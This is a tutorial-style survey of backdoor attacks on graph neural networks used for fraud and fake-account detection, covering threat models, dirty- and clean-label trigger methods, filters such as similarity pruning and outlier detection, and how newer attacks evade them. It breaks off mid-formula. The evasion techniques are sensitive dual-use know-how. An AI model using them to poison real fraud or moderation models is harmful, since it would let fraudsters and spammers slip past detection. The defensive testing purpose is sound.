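# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks: testing for them and defending against them in federated, clean-label and multi-target settings

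## What a backdoored graph neural network is and who could plant one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link them, and each node usually has a list of numbers attached to it, called its features. Social networks, payment records and molecules can all be represented as graphs. In a payment graph, the nodes might be accounts, an edge might mean money moved between two of them, and the features might give an account's age and usual balance. Social platforms use GNNs to recommend friends and posts, and researchers have built them to catch fraud, find fake accounts and screen candidate drugs.

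An attacker who interferes with training can plant a backdoor in a graph neural network. The network then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern. Backdoors appeared in image classifiers in 2017. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the first such attacks on graph neural networks.

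### How a graph neural network reaches a prediction

The basic operation is message passing, in which every node combines its own representation with those of its neighbours. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one layer of it as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $v$ after $l$ layers, and $h_v^{(0)}$ contains its raw features. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\phi$ is a rule for combining them, such as taking the mean or the maximum. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer adds information from one step further away, so after $K$ layers the representation depends on everything within $K$ steps of $v$. This makes GNNs useful, but it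 also means an attacker can influence the prediction for an account without access to that account.

What happens after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, a classifier reads one node's final representation and assigns it a label, such as "fake" or "genuine". In link prediction it reads the representations of two nodes and estimates whether an edge exists between them or will appear. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, so it needs an extra step, the readout, which condenses all the node representations $z_v$ into a single one:

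$$z_G = \text{READOUT}(\{z_v : v \in V\})$$

The readout can be as simple as a sum. Whether a problem is node classification or graph classification depends partly on how it is framed. Zhang, Jia and colleagues treated fake-account detection on Twitter as graph classification, although it could also be framed as node classification. For each user, they built a small graph of that user, the user's followers and the accounts the user follows, and then labelled the whole graph.

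### One attached node

An attacker can change a node's predicted class by attaching a new neighbour to it. In a toy example, a single layer averages one feature per node, ignoring weights, and the classifier assigns class A to averages up to 0.3 and class B to averages above it. A node with feature 0.2 has three neighbours with features 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The average of all four values is 0.20, so the node is in class A. If an attacker attaches one new node with feature 1.0, the average becomes (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.36 and the prediction switches to B, although the features of the original node and its existing neighbours haven't changed.

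Try the same thing on a node with 19 neighbours, where the 20 values again average 0.20. The new average is (20 × 0.20 + 1.0) / 21, or about 0.24, and the node stays in class A. With these numbers a single attached node is enough only against nodes with five neighbours or fewer, and the node with 19 neighbours takes three. Averaging dilutes whatever an attacker adds. (Other combining rules behave differently: a maximum would not dilute it at all.)

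So far, the attacker has only fed a misleading input to a sound classifier at test time, which is called an evasion attack, or adversarial example. A backdoor changes the model itself. For example, every node could have a second feature that is 0 throughout the ordinary data, and the classifier's score could be the first average plus $w$ times the second. A feature that never varies doesn't help a model fit clean data, so we can assume that training on clean data gives $w = 0$. An attacker then adds examples to the training data, each with the label B and an attached node whose second feature is 1. A positive $w$ now helps to fit the training data, and training might settle on $w = 2$.

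If one node with both features at 1 is attached to the earlier node with 19 neighbours, the earlier node's score becomes 5/21 + 2 × 1/21, or about 0.33, and its classification changes to B. Without the attached node, its score is 0.20, the same as in the clean model. Every other ordinary node also keeps its old score, so a test on ordinary data would show nothing wrong.

### Terms and measures

The trigger is the pattern that activates the backdoor, and the target class is the label it produces. A trigger is most often a small subgraph, but it can also change only node features, without changing any edges. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out that feature-only triggers are harder for existing defences because there is no unusual structure to find. In node classification, the attacker attaches the trigger to chosen nodes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) describes these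 node-level backdoors as a particular concern for social networks, since a small local attachment barely changes the overall graph.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples to which the attacker adds a trigger. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, who call it poisoning intensity, used 5% as their default, which is about 49 of the 987 training graphs in their Twitter data.

Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class:

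$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs classified as the target class}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

The count normally leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and the clean accuracy drop is how much it falls after poisoning or after a defence is applied. An attacker wants a high ASR and a drop close to zero, because a visibly worse model may never be deployed. In the Twitter experiment, the clean model's accuracy was 0.71 and the backdoored model's was 0.69, with an ASR of 0.82. Zhang, Jia and colleagues use "backdoor accuracy" for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs, while other papers use the term for the ASR.

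The same paper compared a full backdoor with each of its two halves alone. It measured how often graphs from other classes were classified as the target class with no trigger, with the trigger only in the training graphs, with it only in the test graphs, and with it in both.

| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
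| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The Bitcoin dataset contains 658 transactions, each licit or illicit, and the COLLAB task is to classify researchers into three fields of physics by their networks of collaborators. The Twitter column shows the pattern expected of a backdoor, in which the trigger and the poisoning each have little effect alone but a large effect together. On COLLAB, over half of the triggered graphs landed in the target class even when the model was clean, so poisoning added only 0.23 to the ASR. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same triggers affect an unpoisoned model. The target class in COLLAB also had the most training graphs, and the authors think the model tended to default to it when a trigger made a graph hard to classify.

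It helps defenders that a backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the test data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists backdoors in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both, which is more than evasion requires. In return, backdoors are more convenient for the attacker. According to Zhang, Jia and colleagues, earlier evasion attacks on graph classifiers needed a different, optimised change for each graph and had limited success against an unknown model, whereas one backdoor trigger works on many graphs and the attacker does not have to know the victim's architecture. Keeping the architecture secret therefore offers little protection.

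### Questions that scope a real system

Whether backdoors are a concern for a given system depends mostly on who can access or change each part of it. Six questions cover most of this, and they follow NIST's list of attacker capabilities fairly closely.

- Who supplies the training data? On a social platform every user creates nodes and edges, so outsiders write part of the training set as a matter of course. A hospital that builds graphs from its own records is much less exposed. The amount matters as well as the access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on backdoors assumes attackers can alter unrealistically large fractions of the data.

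- Who assigns the labels? An attacker who can set labels can mount a dirty-label attack: put the trigger into examples of any class and relabel them as the target class. An attacker who cannot is left with a clean-label attack, in which triggers go only into examples that truly belong to the target class. NIST regards the clean-label setting as the more realistic one and notes that it typically takes more poisoned examples.

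- Who trains the model? Yang, Li and Li name two common ways to lose control here, outsourcing the training to a cloud company and starting from a pre-trained model found online. Whoever runs the training can change the loss function, the code or the finished weights. Inspecting one's own dataset will not reveal that.

- Does anyone else take part in training? Joint training gives every participant a channel into the shared model.

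- How many different wrong answers would pay? A multi-target attack plants several triggers in one model, each leading to a different class. *BadImplant* (2026) studies such attacks on graph classification. They matter for the choice of defence too, because a defence that looks for one suspicious class may miss poison spread thinly over several.

- Can the attacker alter inputs after deployment? If not, the trigger never reaches the model and the backdoor stays dormant. In fraud and spam the answer is nearly always yes, since the attacker's own accounts are the inputs.

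### Banks that train a fraud detector together

A single bank sees only its own customers' transactions, and privacy rules stop it from collecting everyone else's. Federated graph learning is one way round this. The data holders, called clients, each keep their data and train a shared GNN by sending model updates to a server. In every round the server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on its own graphs, and the server averages the $n$ models that come back:

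$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_t^i$$

where $w_t^i$ stands for the weights that client $i$ returns in round $t$. This is federated averaging in its simplest form. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *More is Better (Mostly)*, the first study of backdoors in this setting, mention banks as a natural group of clients.

Suppose one of the banks is malicious, or has a malicious employee or an intruder on its training servers. That bank supplies its own data and assigns its own labels, so it can mount a dirty-label attack. Nobody outside can check, because federated training is meant to keep each client's data private, and Xu and colleagues note that existing federated frameworks have no function for verifying that a client trained correctly. Averaging dilutes the attacker's influence, since with 13 banks one bank's weights count for one thirteenth, but the attacker can poison every round.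 If two or more clients collude, each can also train on its own local trigger, and these combine into a global trigger.

The banks' customers are a separate threat. They cannot alter labels or weights, but they can make the payments that form the graph. A customer who wants the model to classify a certain payment pattern as legitimate could start by making legitimate payments that contain it, which is a clean-label attack. Fraud that no one reports may also enter the training data as legitimate, which in effect gives the customer a false label without access to the labelling system.

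When a detector labels everything either "fraud" or "legitimate", most attackers only want it to label fraud as legitimate, so attacks with several target classes are a low priority here. They would be a higher priority if the model also sorted payments into approve, hold and refuse.

Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, has tried something close to this arrangement (Swift, 2025). In trials with 13 financial institutions, a jointly trained model caught twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The training data came from ten million artificial transactions, and a second phase was to use real ones. According to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*, each bank trains the model internally and sends only what the model has learned to a server that Swift manages. The banks would also share fraud labels, which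 could widen the exposure because a false label from one bank might end up in another bank's training data. Swift does not describe the model as a GNN, so the trials are evidence that banks will train models together, but not that those models are GNNs.

### A platform that labels fake accounts in-house

A social platform might have staff review a sample of accounts, label each as fake or genuine, and train a GNN on the labelled accounts. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) uses a very similar case to argue that most published attacks are impractical. In its example, Twitter keeps its fake-account labels in a well-protected back-end system, where outsiders have almost no chance of changing them.

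That rules out dirty-label attacks as long as staff decisions are the only labels. If the platform also counts user reports as labels, a group that files reports in bulk regains some control over the labels. Federated attacks do not apply, since nobody else takes part in training. If the platform bought or downloaded a model instead, whoever trained it could have planted a backdoor.

An attacker can still use a clean-label attack, in which no label is wrong. The attacker runs accounts that behave like real people's, so reviewers rightly mark them genuine, and builds the trigger into their connections or profiles. Later the attacker puts the same trigger on accounts that send spam. Zhang, Ma and Dai assume that the attacker can attach triggers to nodes in the labelled training set, but a platform could make this difficult. Outsiders do not know which accounts the staff will review. If staff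 label one account in a thousand at random, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned training examples has to place triggers on roughly 100,000 accounts. Reviewing a random sample, instead of whatever draws attention, takes little effort and makes the attack harder.

An attacker might want to have a rival's real account marked as fake, as well as to pass off fake accounts as genuine. Many platforms let anyone follow anyone, so the attacker may be able to attach nodes to other people's accounts. A tester should therefore try a trigger for each of the two classes.

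### What is known about real use and real incidents

GNNs are used in production, and the best evidence comes from recommendation systems. *GiGL* (2025) describes the system behind friend suggestions at Snapchat, which has hundreds of millions of daily users. *LiGNN* (2024) reports that LinkedIn treats its feed of posts from members' contacts as a link-prediction problem, and that a GNN raised the number of daily users who engage with the feed by 0.5%. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (2026) reports that giving the ranking model a GNN's score increased friend additions from recommendations by 16% in a two-week test on live traffic.

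There is less evidence of GNNs in production for fraud detection. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (2025) tests GNNs on tens of millions of sessions from the US bank Capital One and finds gains from the graph structure, but the production model it compares them with was XGBoost, which is based on decision trees. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a fraud-control system that has run for over two years on features computed from transaction graphs, which can be done without a GNN. The vendor Feedzai (2026) sells banks a fraud score based on a method it calls federated learning, but its press release does not mention GNNs.

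The documented deployments mostly predict links, while the attack research mostly concerns classifying nodes and whole graphs. Yang, Li and Li list roughly two dozen attacks, two of which target links. Anyone responsible for a recommender will therefore find less published work to test against than someone with a node classifier.

A web search for a backdoor attack on a deployed GNN turns up only research papers. Real poisoning of machine-learning systems in general is also rarely documented. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris looked for real poisoning by attackers with partial or minimal knowledge of the victim's system. They found no examples in the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, or in well-known papers that claim to be practical. However, some respondents to the survey in *Machine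 Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reported that poisoning had happened to them, although such incidents were rarer than ordinary security breaches.

Raff and colleagues conclude that poisoning is an unrealistic threat for the average company, and that cheap measures are better than expensive robust models. They suggest, for example, cryptographically signing each pair of data and label so that nobody can alter it afterwards. This is sound advice for a company that collects its own data, but it helps much less on a platform whose users create the data, because the trigger is already there when the data is signed. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also concede that an error engineered by an attacker, such as the approval of fraudulent loans, can cost far more than an ordinary one.

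The lack of recorded backdoor attacks is also weaker evidence that they don't happen than it would be for most other attacks. A successful backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so a victim who sees a handful of missed frauds has little reason to suspect the model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the access backdoors require does exist in industry, but usually to a smaller share of the data than researchers assume. This is a reason to start testing a GNN at poisoning rates well below 5%, using the number of examples an outsider could realistically get into the training set.

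## Testing a model against attacks that change training labels

The relabelled examples in a dirty-label attack have little in common except the trigger, so a model can hardly fit their labels without learning the trigger. This makes the attack a good reference test. In a clean-label attack, for example, the attacker can't change labels, and a tester can compare its ASR with the dirty-label ASR to see how much this restriction weakens the attack.

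Most published attacks are based on five methods that appeared between 2020 and 2025. Each later method fixed one of the weaknesses that simple filters check for.

### A fixed random subgraph

Zhang and colleagues used one small random subgraph as the trigger for every graph they poisoned. Their attacker picks some of a graph's nodes at random and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. By default, the trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph (3 for Bitcoin, 13 for Twitter and 15 for COLLAB) and edges between about 80% of its node pairs.

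A random pattern works well as a trigger because it is rare in natural graphs. Triggers from two generators that imitate real networks had a lower ASR. A new random trigger for every Twitter graph gave an ASR of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a single fixed trigger, so the exact shape hardly mattered. A defender who searches for one repeated subgraph could therefore miss the attack. The trigger's position mattered more, and the ASR on Twitter fell to 0.28 when the trigger replaced the most densely connected part of each graph.

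Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that searches graphs for unusually dense patches. Even when given the trigger's size, the detector found the trigger in only 13% of the poisoned graphs in Bitcoin, 5% in Twitter and 2% in COLLAB. Deleting the patches it did find left the ASR above 0.7 and cut clean accuracy to between 0.53 and 0.59. They considered randomised smoothing more promising, which takes a majority vote over many thinned-out copies of a graph.

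Rare local structure is a better sign of a trigger than dense local structure. In graph classification, *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) found that changed labels help anomaly detectors, because a relabelled graph no longer has the structure typical of its class. Keeping the labels correct made poisoned graphs harder to detect but lowered the attack success rate. The paper also identifies the rare subgraph used as a trigger as a sign of poisoning. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense* uses rarity in a quick first screen, which scores each node on how rare and how dense its local structure is. The screen ignores node features, so it should be unable to detect triggers that change only features.

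### Learning a trigger for each input

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) introduced GTA, an attack that replaces the fixed subgraph with a trigger generator, a small network that produces edges and node features to suit the part of the graph under attack. In a node-classification test on a network of Bitcoin transactions, a fully connected trigger with the same learned features everywhere had an ASR of 52%. Learning the trigger's edges as well raised this to 69%, and tailoring the trigger to each location raised it to 90%. On a network of Facebook pages, the tailored trigger reached only 69%, possibly because every feature there is 0 or 1, which limits what a trigger can do. A tester should restrict triggers to values that real data could contain, or the ASR will overstate the risk.

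In the original GTA attack, the attacker alters the weights of a pre-trained model and publishes the model. Later papers reuse GTA's generator to poison training data with changed labels, and "GTA" in a comparison table usually refers to this later version.

These later attacks all solve roughly the same two-level problem. For triggers $g_i$ attached to nodes $v_i$, it is

$$\min_{\theta_g} \; \sum_{v_i \in V_U} \ell\left(f_{\theta_s^*}(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_t\right) + \beta\, L_{\text{hide}}(\theta_g)$$

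$$\text{where} \quad \theta_s^* = \arg\min_{\theta_s} \; \sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\left(f_{\theta_s}(v_i),\, y_i\right) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\left(f_{\theta_s}(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_t\right)$$

The second line is the inner loop, which trains a surrogate model $f$ with weights $\theta_s$ on the poisoned data in the ordinary way. The surrogate stands in for the unknown victim model. $V_L$ is the set of honestly labelled nodes, $y_i$ is the label of node $v_i$, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the prediction matches the label. $V_P$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $\tilde{v}_i$ is a poisoned node with its trigger attached, and $y_t$ is the target label given to every poisoned node.

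The first line is the outer loop, which adjusts the generator's weights $\theta_g$ so that the trained surrogate, $\theta_s^*$, assigns triggered nodes to the target class. The sum runs over the unlabelled nodes $V_U$, a much larger set than $V_P$, because the trigger has to work on nodes the attacker has not seen. $L_{\text{hide}}$ penalises triggers that a filter would detect, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The number of poisoned nodes and the trigger size each have a fixed maximum throughout.

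The two loops depend on each other, since the best trigger depends on the model, which in turn depends on the trigger. Fully retraining the surrogate after every change would be slow, so the attacks alternate between a few steps of surrogate training and an adjustment to the generator. Recent attacks still use this scheme. *HeteroHBA* (2025) applies it to graphs with several types of node, and *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) applies it to triggers chosen from a set sampled from the real graph.

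Learning the trigger helps most when the attacker can poison only a few nodes. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared GTA, which learns its trigger, with two fixed triggers on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer-science papers. With 80 poisoned nodes, GTA had an ASR of 37%, while both fixed triggers stayed below 0.1%. With 800 poisoned nodes, GTA reached 83%, and the fixed triggers reached 35% and 54%.

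### Similarity pruning

In many real graphs, neighbours resemble each other; papers, for instance, tend to cite papers on the same subject. A random trigger's features are unrelated to those of the node it attaches to, and GTA's generator is not trained to make the two similar, so the edges that attach the trigger stand out.

Similarity pruning removes such edges before training. It computes the cosine similarity of the features at the two ends of every edge, which is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common, and deletes the edges with the lowest scores. Dai and colleagues deleted the lowest 10% on OGB-arxiv after poisoning 2,400 nodes. GTA's ASR fell from 95% to 1%, and the ASRs of the two fixed triggers fell from 61% and 71% to 9% and 31%. Also discarding the labels of the nodes on the deleted edges reduced the fixed triggers' ASRs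 to 3% and 15%. Dai and colleagues call the effect on accuracy negligible, but on graphs with no attack, pruning lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on OGB-arxiv and 3.4 on Cora, a small citation network. It did not lower accuracy on Pubmed, another citation network.

The same paper introduced UGBA, an attack that gets past this filter. Its $L_{\text{hide}}$ penalizes trigger edges whose two ends are less similar than a set threshold. To choose which nodes to poison, UGBA groups nodes by their learned representations and favours typical members of each group that have few neighbours. Grouping avoids using the budget on near-duplicates, and a wrong label on a node with few neighbours reduces clean accuracy less. With pruning in place, UGBA's ASR was still at least 90% on all four datasets in the study.

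### Outlier detection

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. The feature vectors (1, 2) and (100, 200) have a similarity of 1, although the second is a hundred times longer. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that UGBA's generator exploits this by producing trigger nodes with very large features. Extreme values are easy for a model to associate with the target class, so a generator tends to produce them unless it is constrained.

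Outlier detection looks for nodes like these. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used DOMINANT, a detector built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and connections and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs common kinds of node more accurately than unusual ones. The defender trains it on the suspect graph itself, removes the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction error, and applies the same cut-off to inputs at test time. On OGB-arxiv, this reduced the ASR of GTA from 93% to 0% and that of UGBA from 98% to 0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data.

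The weakest of the three attack types still worked with the filter on. One of the fixed triggers had an ASR of 43% without the filter and 42% with it, because its features were based on the mean and spread of the real data and so were not unusual.

DPGBA, the attack introduced in the same paper, tries to learn a trigger with ordinary features. It trains a detector to distinguish trigger nodes from typical real ones, and a generator to produce trigger nodes that the detector classifies as real. The generator's success against the detector serves as $L_{\text{hide}}$. Using this term alone lowered the ASR, since ordinary-looking triggers are harder for a model to learn. The attack therefore also rewards triggers that make the surrogate's representations of poisoned nodes similar to each other and to those of real members of the target class. With outlier detection in place, its ASR stayed between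 92% and 95%.

### Triggers that leave the edges alone

SPEAR (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes a few feature values on the target node itself. It adds no nodes or edges, so a filter has no attachment to remove.

In SPEAR, the attacker poisons nodes from every class, preferring those that a clean model is least sure about. If a node clearly belongs to its class, its features interfere with the trigger and make it harder to learn. SPEAR selects the features that contribute most to predictions across all labelled nodes, and a generator sets how much to change each one based on the node's neighbourhood. The method can exclude features an attacker could not plausibly alter, such as a credit record. A tester should use this option, because many attributes in a payment or account graph are outside the attacker's control.

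### Published results

The table gives the budget and results for each attack with no defence in place. The first five rows predate 2025 and give historical context. The SPEAR row comes from a rerun in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*. The three most recent attacks all use Cora, Pubmed, Flickr (a network of images) and OGB-arxiv, and the table lists their budgets in that order.

| Attack | Task and data | Poisoned examples | Trigger size | ASR | Clean accuracy |
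|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph (2021) | Graphs: Bitcoin, Twitter, COLLAB | 5% of training graphs | 3, 13 and 15 nodes | 75–82% | 69–75%, down 2–3 points |
| GTA, original form (2020) | Graphs: malware and molecules | None; alters a model using 1% of the data | 2–6 nodes tried | 98–100% | Down 0–1.4 points |
| | Nodes: Bitcoin, Facebook | None; alters a model | As above | 69–90% | Down 0.9–2.4 points |
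| UGBA (2023) | Nodes: four datasets | 10, 40, 80, 160 | 3 nodes | 92–97% | 84, 85, 46, 64% |
| DPGBA (2024) | Nodes: four datasets | 10, 40, 160, 565 | 3 nodes | 93–97% | 84, 85, 46, 66% |
| SPEAR (2025, rerun 2026) | Nodes: four datasets | 40, 160, 160, 565 | 2% of features, at least 5 | 93–100% | 84, 85, 44, 67% |

The budgets are small relative to the whole graph but much larger relative to the labelled nodes, which is the comparison that matters. In the UGBA and DPGBA experiments, only a tenth of the nodes had labels, so ten poisoned nodes are 0.4% of Cora's nodes but roughly 4% of its labelled examples. The 2026 rerun poisoned 40 nodes, which would be around 15% of the labelled examples at the same labelling rate. Few outsiders could poison that large a share of a real training set.

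The rerun is still the best comparison because it applied the same test to GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR, with and without each filter. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Attack | Filter | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | None | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| | Similarity pruning | 21 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| | Outlier detection | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| UGBA | None | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
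| | Similarity pruning | 97 | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| | Outlier detection | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| DPGBA | None | 97 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| | Similarity pruning | 21 | 41 | 92 | 0 |
| | Outlier detection | 94 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| SPEAR | None | 97 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| | Similarity pruning | 100 | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| | Outlier detection | 99 | 90 | 90 | 73 |

DPGBA, the newest subgraph attack, gets past outlier detection, but pruning removes it completely on OGB-arxiv, where UGBA keeps an ASR of 93%. The feature similarities in the same paper explain this difference. On OGB-arxiv, an ordinary node's average similarity to its neighbourhood is 0.83, compared with 0.80 for UGBA's trigger nodes and only 0.09 for DPGBA's. This explanation doesn't fit Flickr, where DPGBA's trigger nodes are also unlike their neighbours but pruning barely affects the attack.

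Outlier detection did worse against GTA on the two small graphs than it had in 2024, when it reduced the ASR to 0 on both. The larger poisoning budget may be part of the reason. Forty poisoned nodes with three-node triggers add 120 trigger nodes to Cora, while a 3% cut removes only about 70 nodes from its training graph. This can't be the whole explanation, since UGBA's ASR fell to 0 with the same number of triggers. A defender who removes a fixed share of nodes should check that this removes more nodes than an attacker could add as triggers.

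Some of the remaining ASRs are probably not due to a backdoor. Pruning leaves GTA with an ASR of 21% on Cora and 22% on Pubmed, and in the 2023 experiments every attack that pruning defeated still had an ASR of about 16–20% on Cora and 22–28% on Pubmed. A clean model may put about the same share of test nodes in the target class. Running the same triggered inputs through an unpoisoned model would show whether it does.

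Pruning raised SPEAR's ASR on three of the four datasets. This makes sense if the trigger is in the node's own features, because deleting edges to dissimilar neighbours removes the ordinary values that would have diluted it. RIGBD and CoGBD go further than either filter by also changing how the model trains, but only CoGBD stopped SPEAR in this comparison.

### Which triggers to test with

A tester should include at least one fixed, one learned and one feature-based trigger, and run each at several budgets, starting with the smallest number of examples an outsider could plausibly poison. The surrogate should have a different architecture from the production model, as a real attacker's probably would. This difference need not weaken the attack much. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained DPGBA's triggers on one architecture and had an ASR of at least 91% on each of three architectures.

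The fixed trigger takes little compute, needs no surrogate model, and shows what an attacker with little skill could do. If it succeeds at a realistic budget, the system has a serious problem. A tester who omits it could see outlier detection reduce the success rate of GTA and UGBA to 0 and conclude that the filter removes triggers in general, when a cruder trigger with ordinary features would have passed through.

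Testing with a learned trigger measures what a capable attacker could do with a small budget. On OGB-arxiv with 80 poisoned nodes, a test with only fixed triggers would have found almost no exposure, although GTA succeeded more than a third of the time. UGBA suits tests of similarity pruning, and DPGBA suits tests of outlier detection. A pipeline with both filters, or with an unfamiliar one, needs testing with both attacks. Stopping GTA alone is weak evidence that a defence works, because GTA is easy to filter out. However, GTA is the only one of the three designed for graph classification as well as node classification.

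The feature-based trigger matters most where attackers control their own attributes, such as profile text on a social platform. SPEAR targets node classifiers, so anyone testing a graph classifier would have to adapt it. Leaving this trigger out is the most serious omission, because similarity pruning can then look like a complete solution. On OGB-arxiv, pruning cut GTA's attack success rate from 93% to nearly 0 but left SPEAR's at 99%.

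## Testing against attacks that leave every label correct

When an organisation labels its training data in-house, an outside attacker is usually limited to a clean-label attack, which rechecking the labels will not reveal. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, describe an automated check that should expose dirty-label attacks. It extracts the small structures that characterise each class and flags any training graph that lacks the structures of the class it is labelled as, as a relabelled graph does. A correctly labelled graph with a trigger should pass this check.

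In exchange, the attacker usually gets a weaker backdoor. A model can fit correctly labelled examples by their ordinary features, so training puts little weight on the trigger. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model computes a score $s$ for an example's label and converts it into a probability $p$. With the usual classification loss, $\ell = -\log p$, the example pushes the score up with strength

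$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = 1 - p$$

and the same push strengthens any link between the trigger and the label. An example with a wrong label might start at $p = 0.05$, which gives a push of 0.95. A typical member of the target class might start at 0.95 and give a push of only 0.05, a nineteenth as much. An unusual member that the model puts at 0.5 gives 0.5. Several clean-label attacks therefore poison the examples that a clean model is least sure about.

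Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, compared the ASR of one kind of trigger with correct labels and with changed ones. Against GraphSAGE, a common GNN architecture, the average ASR over Cora's seven classes was 80% with correct labels and 96% with changed ones. On Pubmed the averages were 76% and 82%. On Flickr and on CiteSeer, another citation network, they differed by less than two points. The difference also varied by class, and for one Cora class, keeping the labels correct cut the ASR from 99% to 48%.

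### Dirty-label attacks without the wrong labels

Zhang, Ma and Dai adapted GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to the clean-label setting by letting them poison only labelled nodes of the target class. They also adapted Xu and Picek's random-graph trigger to node classification. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, the random trigger had an ASR of 22.2%, GTA 38.4%, UGBA 71.1% and DPGBA 64.2%. When they can change labels, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all exceed 95% on this dataset. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes to 300 raised none of the four clean-label ASRs by more than a percentage point.

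Poisoning more nodes helps at first. UGBA's ASR on Pubmed rose from 12% with 10 poisoned nodes to 64% with 30, then stayed there up to 50. Beyond a few dozen nodes, the trigger itself seems to limit the ASR.

To find out why, Zhang, Ma and Dai used GNNExplainer, a tool that identifies the parts of a graph a prediction depends on most. For each poisoned node, they took the few nodes that mattered most to its prediction and recorded how often trigger nodes were among them, a measure they call the important rate of triggers. On Cora, counting the top three nodes, the rate was 12% for the random trigger, 21% for GTA, 34% for DPGBA and 42% for UGBA. Ranking the four attacks by ASR gives the same order. Even with UGBA, the poisoned nodes' ordinary neighbours mattered more than the trigger in most predictions.

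### Making the trigger dominate the prediction

BA-Logic, the attack that Zhang, Ma and Dai built on this finding, changes both the choice of nodes and the training of the trigger generator. To choose nodes, it trains a GNN on the clean graph and scores every labelled node $v$ of the target class $y_t$ as

$$U(v) = \left(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\right) - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p(y_j \mid v)\,\log p(y_j \mid v)$$

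where $p(y_j \mid v)$ is the model's probability for class $y_j$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The first term is large when the model doubts the node's true label. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the prediction, which is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly. BA-Logic poisons the nodes with the highest scores.

The entropy term has a noticeable effect. ECGBA, an earlier clean-label attack, uses a one-node trigger and poisons nodes that a surrogate model misclassifies as the target class. Giving it BA-Logic's selection rule raised its ASR on Cora from 35% to 57%, but the same change added less than a point to UGBA on every dataset, so better selection can't account for most of BA-Logic's advantage.

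Most of it comes from the generator's objective. BA-Logic measures the importance of a node by how much the target-class score changes when that node's features change slightly:

$$S(v_j) = \left\| \frac{\partial \tilde{y}_i^{\,t}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_j} \right\|_2$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the surrogate's target-class score for node $v_i$ with its trigger attached, and $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the feature vector of a trigger node or a clean node nearby. The generator then pays a penalty whenever the trigger's total importance does not exceed that of the clean nodes by a margin $T$:

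$$L_A = \sum_{v_i} \max\left(0,\; T - \left(\sum_{v_g \in g_i} S(v_g) - \sum_{v_c \in N(v_i)} S(v_c)\right)\right)$$

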